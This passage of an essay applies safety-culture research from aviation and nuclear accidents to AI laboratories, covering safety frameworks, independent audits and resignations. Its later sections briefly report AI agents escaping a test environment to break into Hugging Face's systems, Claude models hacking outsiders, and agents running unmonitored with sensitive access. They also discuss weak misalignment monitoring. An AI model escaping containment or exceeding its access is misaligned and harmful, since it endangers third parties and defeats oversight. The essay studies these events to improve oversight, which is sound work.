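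The three programs count as political solutions because they redistribute power inside the airline. The chief executive gave up some of the company's power to punish, and line managers lost access to names they could otherwise have demanded. The union gained a place in the process and presumably could withdraw its cooperation if the airline broke the agreement. Pidgeon and O'Leary call such systems "institutional self-design", meaning that an organization deliberately changes its own rules in order to learn.

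The United States separates the two roles more completely. Pilots send their reports to NASA, which has no authority over them. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates pilots, waives penalties for many accidental violations if the pilot reports within ten days. Reason counts this separation, along with confidentiality and protection from discipline, among the main things that make people trust a reporting system. NASA received more than 30,000 reports in 1995.

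### How much the figures prove

O'Leary, Macrae and Pidgeon present the following figures as evidence that the airline's approach worked.

| | 1994 | 2001 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air safety reports | 4,613 | 9,345 | about doubled |
| Reports rated high risk | 123 | 19 | fell about sixfold |
| High-risk share of reports | 2.7% | 0.2% | fell about thirteenfold |

The share exaggerates the improvement. If the airline had rated 123 events as high risk in both years, the share would still have halved because pilots filed twice as many reports. The count is a better measure. The number of flights varied by only about 3 percent either way, so less flying does not explain the fall in the count, and the fall is much too large to be chance. More reporting should, if anything, have raised the count.

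But British Airways rated its own events. An investigator placed each one on a grid by severity and probability of recurrence. O'Leary and his co-authors admit that for the most serious events the rating depended on a practitioner's instinct. In a companion paper in Johnson's volume, the same three researchers report that investigators gave a lot of weight to how recently and how often similar events had occurred. This could make the numbers fall faster than the danger, because once a type of event becomes rare, an investigator will think the next one less likely to recur and may rate it lower even though it was just as dangerous as the earlier ones. Also, 1994 was the first year of standardized ratings, so staff may have used the top categories more freely while getting used to the system. The flight recordings could be a better test, because the software applies thresholds set in advance.

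There was no control group either, and an airline without these programs might also have had fewer serious incidents by 2001. British Airways was replacing its older aircraft during these years, and training and equipment may have improved as well. The people presenting the figures were not neutral, since O'Leary worked for the airline and Pidgeon had already argued for this kind of solution.

The figures also cannot have been Pidgeon's evidence in 1997, because they run to 2001. Reason's 1997 book gives earlier figures, which have the same weaknesses. Pilots more than tripled their rate of reporting between 1990 and 1995, and the number of severe and high-risk events fell by two-thirds between the first half of 1993 and the first half of 1995.

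Reporting does not always reduce accidents. Reason describes a Swedish study of workplace injuries in which workers made more suggestions under a new reporting scheme, but accidents did not fall significantly. After the researchers trained people to recognize dangerous incidents, injuries became 56 percent less severe, but accidents were as frequent as before. Workplace injuries are a different problem from plane crashes, so these results may not hold for airlines.

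Even a real sixfold fall would be weak evidence about Perrow's normal accidents. The companion paper concedes that most reports describe one or two familiar failures that the airline's defenses coped with, whereas major accidents tend to combine many failures in new ways. It suggests using safety imagination when assessing reports, but the researchers did not know how to build that into a system handling about 150 a week.

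On balance, the programs probably made British Airways safer, because they helped the airline find problems it could fix. It is hard to say how much of the fall they caused.

### Accountability and just culture

An obvious objection is that this lets people escape blame for their mistakes. A pilot who knows that a report will bring protection may take less care, and passengers can reasonably expect someone to answer for a mistake that endangered them. In 1978 the English judge Lord Denning ruled that a single failure could justify dismissal in some highly skilled jobs. GAIN quotes the American Law Institute's more general argument that the threat of punishment gives people an extra motive to think before they act.

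GAIN also quotes a reply from two legal scholars, Robinson and Grall, who argue that a negligent person is by definition unaware of the risk, so the threat of punishment arguably cannot deter them. This goes a little too far, since a threat can make people check their work more carefully in general. But it also makes them hide the mistakes they still make. Pilots already have a strong motive not to crash, so the extra care is probably small compared with the information lost.

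Reason accepts part of the objection. He thinks a "no-blame" culture is neither feasible nor desirable, because workers would not respect an amnesty that covered sabotage or flying drunk. He proposes a "just culture" instead, in which people trust that they can report honest errors but also know which conduct the organization will punish. Recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, remains punishable. The British Airways instruction already worked roughly like this. It may even allow punishment for some negligence, since its clause about failing to act could cover it.

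Reason suggests asking a series of questions to decide individual cases. Did the person intend the harm? Had they taken alcohol or drugs? Did they knowingly break a safety rule, and if so, could people actually follow it? Would someone else with similar training and experience have done the same thing? Do they have a history of unsafe acts? In his foreword to GAIN's guide, Reason says that aviation organizations that have tried to draw this line judge only around 10 percent of the actions behind bad events culpable. If that is right, an organization can protect the great majority of reports without excusing the worst behavior.

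The question about a similar colleague is called the substitution test. Three Mile Island comes close to a real example of it, because different operators had already made the same mistake at Davis-Besse. By this test, the Three Mile Island operators did not deserve the blame they received.

If any trained operator would have made the same mistake, the fault probably lies in the design, the training or the management, but the test does not determine who should answer for the accident, because Reason's questions are about individual unsafe acts. Rules that protect pilots do not oblige managers to act on their reports, and the distorted learning that Sagan found could still occur. British Airways assigned actions to its managers and tracked them, but other organizations are less thorough. ESReDA cites a study of Swedish railways by Cedergren, who found that almost one in five of the accident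 board's recommendations led to no corrective action. The main reasons people gave were that the recommendations were too vague, or that carrying them out was not their job.

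## What can be known about the reliability of AI laboratories

Pidgeon's 1997 paper is not about AI, but later writers have applied this research to AI laboratories, with poorer evidence than Turner or the Berkeley group had. An inquiry after a disaster can compel an organization to open its files, whereas a laboratory that is still operating largely decides what outsiders see. The evidence so far consists of analogies with other industries, company documents, reports by invited inspectors and the testimony of people who resigned.

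### Analogies with other industries

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argued early on, in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), that when people use AI in high-risk work, they and the AI system together have to function as a high-reliability organization.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) draws on both theories and adopts a proposal by Shrivastava and colleagues for reconciling them, in which the two theories describe different stages in an organization's life. At first the staff follow good procedures. Then a good safety record makes them complacent, and each team finds quicker ways of working, a change Scott Snook called "practical drift". This causes little trouble while the teams work separately. But in an emergency they suddenly depend on each other to follow the written procedure, and some no longer do.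 High-reliability research explains how organizations resist the drift, and Perrow's theory explains what happens when they fail.

The proposal is plausible, but it lets HRO researchers explain away any accident by saying that the organization had already stopped being an HRO. To test it, someone would have to measure the drift before the accident.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI laboratories now show the conditions for such drift. They rely on Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after NASA launched it in freezing weather. Engineers had found erosion in the booster rockets' seals after earlier flights, and each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. It can happen without recklessness, and the managers who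 approved the launch believed it was safe.

Barkett and colleagues find four causes in the *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and Boeing 737 MAX cases, and they think all four are present at AI laboratories. Competition makes safety work look like delay, so people who urge caution have to prove there is a danger. The laboratories treat past releases without a disaster as evidence that the next one will be safe. Safety researchers work apart from the people who decide on releases, so their warnings may not get through. The laboratories also write and enforce the policies that should restrain them, much as Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX.

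An argument from a clean record is no stronger for AI than it was for nuclear weapons, and the next model may not resemble the earlier ones. Anthropic makes this kind of argument in its *Risk Report* (August 2026), citing its experience with earlier models as one reason to think its current ones are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, meaning goals or tendencies their developers did not intend. The company also relies on a direct assessment of the models and acknowledges that their tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

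Barkett and colleagues chose their three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and all three ended in an accident. Perrow's complaint about investigations that leave out the organizations that did not fail therefore applies to their study too. They concede that "consistency is not proof", since safety researchers might also resign from laboratories that were learning, and those laboratories might also revise their policies. They propose checking whether revisions follow new safety findings, which would suggest learning, or a competitor's moves, which would suggest drift. The test is sensible, but both kinds of event happen so often in this industry that the timing of a single revision will rarely show which one prompted it.

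Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, warn against treating a safety culture as a component to install, as a laboratory might if it tried to correct drift by adopting the five habits of an HRO. They take the point from Silbey, who complained that engineers think of culture as something like an operating system. They reject the framing of AI itself as a future catastrophe and write mostly about systems already in use, but their examples also apply to laboratories. At Silicon Valley Bank, for example, the risk department found in a test that rising interest rates would badly hurt the bank's bond holdings, and it responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, such losses set off the run that destroyed the bank.

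The bank failed even though it had a risk department, a test and a correct warning. Kroll and colleagues conclude that internal critics need independence, information, protection from retaliation and real influence over decisions. An organization also has to agree beforehand that certain concerns will make it stop. Otherwise people will argue about whether to stop each time a concern is raised, usually with a deadline approaching.

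### Company documents

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' published policies for controlling catastrophic risks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, OpenAI scored 33 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The standard was deliberately demanding, but a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

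Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less on the criterion for everyday risk culture. NVIDIA scored highest, with 75 percent, because it described interviewing engineers about early signs of risk and holding regular safety drills. Anthropic received 50 percent for mandatory information security training, which is a rather narrow part of a safety culture.

The scores for protected reporting varied more. Anthropic got 90 percent. Its staff could anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to the executive in charge of it, and the company promised to protect them from retaliation. Complaints about that executive could go to the board. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI got 25 percent because its framework included a whistleblower policy but no promise not to retaliate.

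These scores measure what companies have promised. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although its framework committed it to share those results. Conversely, a company with good habits and little paperwork would score too low. Similarly, the Navy's organization charts would probably not have shown the Berkeley researchers how carrier crews shared authority in an emergency.

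Companies can also change their promises. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025. In February 2026, the company replaced that policy with a version that dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei has defended the change as necessary for flexibility. That could be true, but one would also expect a drifting company to think so.

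### Outside inspection

An inspector with access to internal records can check some of this. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to interview a company's staff and examine its decision-making and internal use of AI, as well as test its models. They propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and nobody yet knows how to do such an audit.

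METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has inspected Anthropic most often. In October 2025 Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, rated the risk from misaligned models as very low, and the company published METR's review alongside its own. The following year Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. In May METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. If the revisions answered the criticism, they are a small example of an organization learning from an outsider.

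The most informative review for Pidgeon's purposes is Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 20, 2026). They agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July, but they attributed this mainly to the models not yet being capable enough, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

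If METR is right, Anthropic's record through July is weak evidence of how reliable the company will be with stronger models. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant was in a similar position in 1977, when a stuck valve didn't cause a serious accident because the reactor was running at low power.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Five days before they published, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced better terms for later work. A METR team would get access similar to an employee's, an arrangement the company compared to resident bank examiners. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto what they published. The company kept a right to make narrow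 redactions.

The first results appeared on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR disclosed in a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and tell readers that redactions had affected the evidence.

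So Anthropic, which had removed nothing when METR had seen little, removed a great deal once METR had seen more. Inspectors with deeper access will come across more trade secrets, so the removals do not necessarily indicate bad faith. But readers now have to trust METR's judgment on evidence they cannot check.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Perrow's worry about researchers "going native" applies to both companies' arrangements. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in a company they assess, which removes one motive for leniency, but evaluators still need the company's goodwill to keep their access, whereas bank examiners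 have access by law.

METR has also compared companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Repeated comparisons could eventually show which practices are associated with better results, as Bourrier tried to show for nuclear plants. But the evidence will be limited for a long time because only four companies volunteered.

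### An incident and two accounts of it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a report in August, and METR and the research group Redwood produced another. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thought OpenAI's report described useful repairs to the company's training, supervision and infrastructure, but he was disappointed that it contained so little criticism of the company's own decisions and safety culture. He thought the METR and Redwood report revealed much worse failures of human judgment.

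This is the opinion of one blogger with strong views about AI risk. Still, OpenAI's account resembles the one given by the manufacturer of the Three Mile Island reactor, which blamed a valve and the operators. An organization can describe a technical fault and its repair without making anyone senior look bad.

### People who resigned

Staff know things that inspectors may never see. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety reported this in its newsletter and also quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent but judged current models low-risk. People with inside knowledge can disagree about whether to keep working on the technology even when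 they agree that it is very dangerous.

David Robinson's complaint bears more directly on safety culture. Robinson had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and, according to Digital Market Reports in October, quit, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Robinson was unusually well placed to compare what the company knew with what it published. But "broken" is a judgment, and to test it an outsider would need to know which warnings people ignored and what happened to those who gave them.

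Accounts from people who resign are a biased sample of employees' views. People who think a company is safe seldom leave to say so, and those who stay have salaries and shares that may discourage them from criticizing it. Barkett and colleagues suggest placing many resignation accounts on one timeline with policy changes and competitors' releases. If several people who left separately described the same decision, their accounts would be much better evidence than one person's general alarm.

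### Conditions for high reliability

Leveson and colleagues found three conditions at the sites the Berkeley group studied: nearly complete technical knowledge, stable processes and little conflict between safety and other goals. AI laboratories clearly lack the first. Developers cannot yet verify that whatever makes a model behave well in tests will also make it behave well in use. METR reports that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about how to interpret much of the evidence on how far AI is speeding up research.

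AI laboratories also lack stable processes. On the aircraft carriers only the crews changed quickly, but at a laboratory the technology changes within months, so experience with last year's system may be a poor guide to this year's. AI also does a growing part of the work. In a list of complaints against Anthropic that Mowshowitz reprints, the critic Nathan Calvin says that the company's Claude models now lead 26 percent of its AI development tasks.

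The third condition is more debatable. Amodei argues that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry, and can do so far more effectively from the frontier. On that view, moving quickly improves safety in the long run, so there is a safety argument against nearly any delay. Air traffic controllers do not have to deal with such arguments. Stelling and colleagues found that both Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks allowed the companies to consider competitors' weaker safeguards when judging whether their own were adequate. The rationale is that one more risky model adds little risk if another company has already released one. If every company reasons this way, standards can fall a long way without anyone feeling responsible.

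If an AI laboratory does not meet these conditions, the good safety records of aircraft carriers and control towers are no reason to expect a similar record from it. Failing to meet them does not show that the laboratory will have a catastrophe.

### Learning and blame

Pidgeon would want to know whether people can report their own mistakes. The protected channels in company frameworks are mostly for reporting that the company has broken its policy. British Airways protected pilots who reported their own errors, and it is unclear whether an AI researcher who reported leaving an agent with too much access would be protected in the same way. Barkett and colleagues recommend a no-fault reporting system modeled on the American one for pilots. To judge whether it worked, outsiders would need to know how many reports staff filed each year and what the company changed in response.

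There is some evidence of openness about near misses. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists lapses from Anthropic's August report, including agents that ran unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources, and a production training run that trained directly on misaligned behavior. A company that wanted only to protect its reputation would probably have left these out. It is not known how many similar events went unnoticed or were not reported by the people involved.

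Blame also affects what companies tell the public. A misconfiguration is an attractive explanation for an incident because it is quick to fix. Calvin objects that Anthropic, writing to Congress about incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders, said they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from that position, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

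### The case for optimism

Some of the dangers are easier to control than those of a nuclear plant. A reactor core stays hot after a shutdown, but a model does nothing unless someone runs it. Developers can also loosen the coupling. Anthropic's August report distinguishes monitoring that reviews an agent's actions afterwards from safeguards that block an action beforehand. An agent can make a problem worse all night before a reviewer finds it the next morning, whereas a block gives people time to think. Perrow would answer that each safeguard adds complexity, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident did escape by combining several weaknesses. Even so, a system that stops and waits in uncertain cases gives its operators far more time than the crew at Three Mile Island had.

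Companies can delay releases too. Amodei lists Anthropic's delay of its Mythos model among several costly choices the company made for safety. Barkett and colleagues would go further. They would require positive evidence of safety before each stage of a release and give the power to stop it to people outside the chain of command of those who want to ship. Delay helps less if the company is already using the model internally, or if a competitor releases something similar.

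Laboratories also have a warning that NASA and Boeing mostly lacked, because many of their staff study how AI could go wrong and can read the research on earlier disasters. Outsiders' access has also improved quickly. None of the twelve frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored promised to let evaluators publish without interference, but within a year Anthropic had given up its veto over METR.

Most of this still depends on the companies' consent. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the framework that the developer itself published. This may make companies keep their promises, but it also gives them a reason to promise less. A legal right of access for inspectors would not have that drawback.
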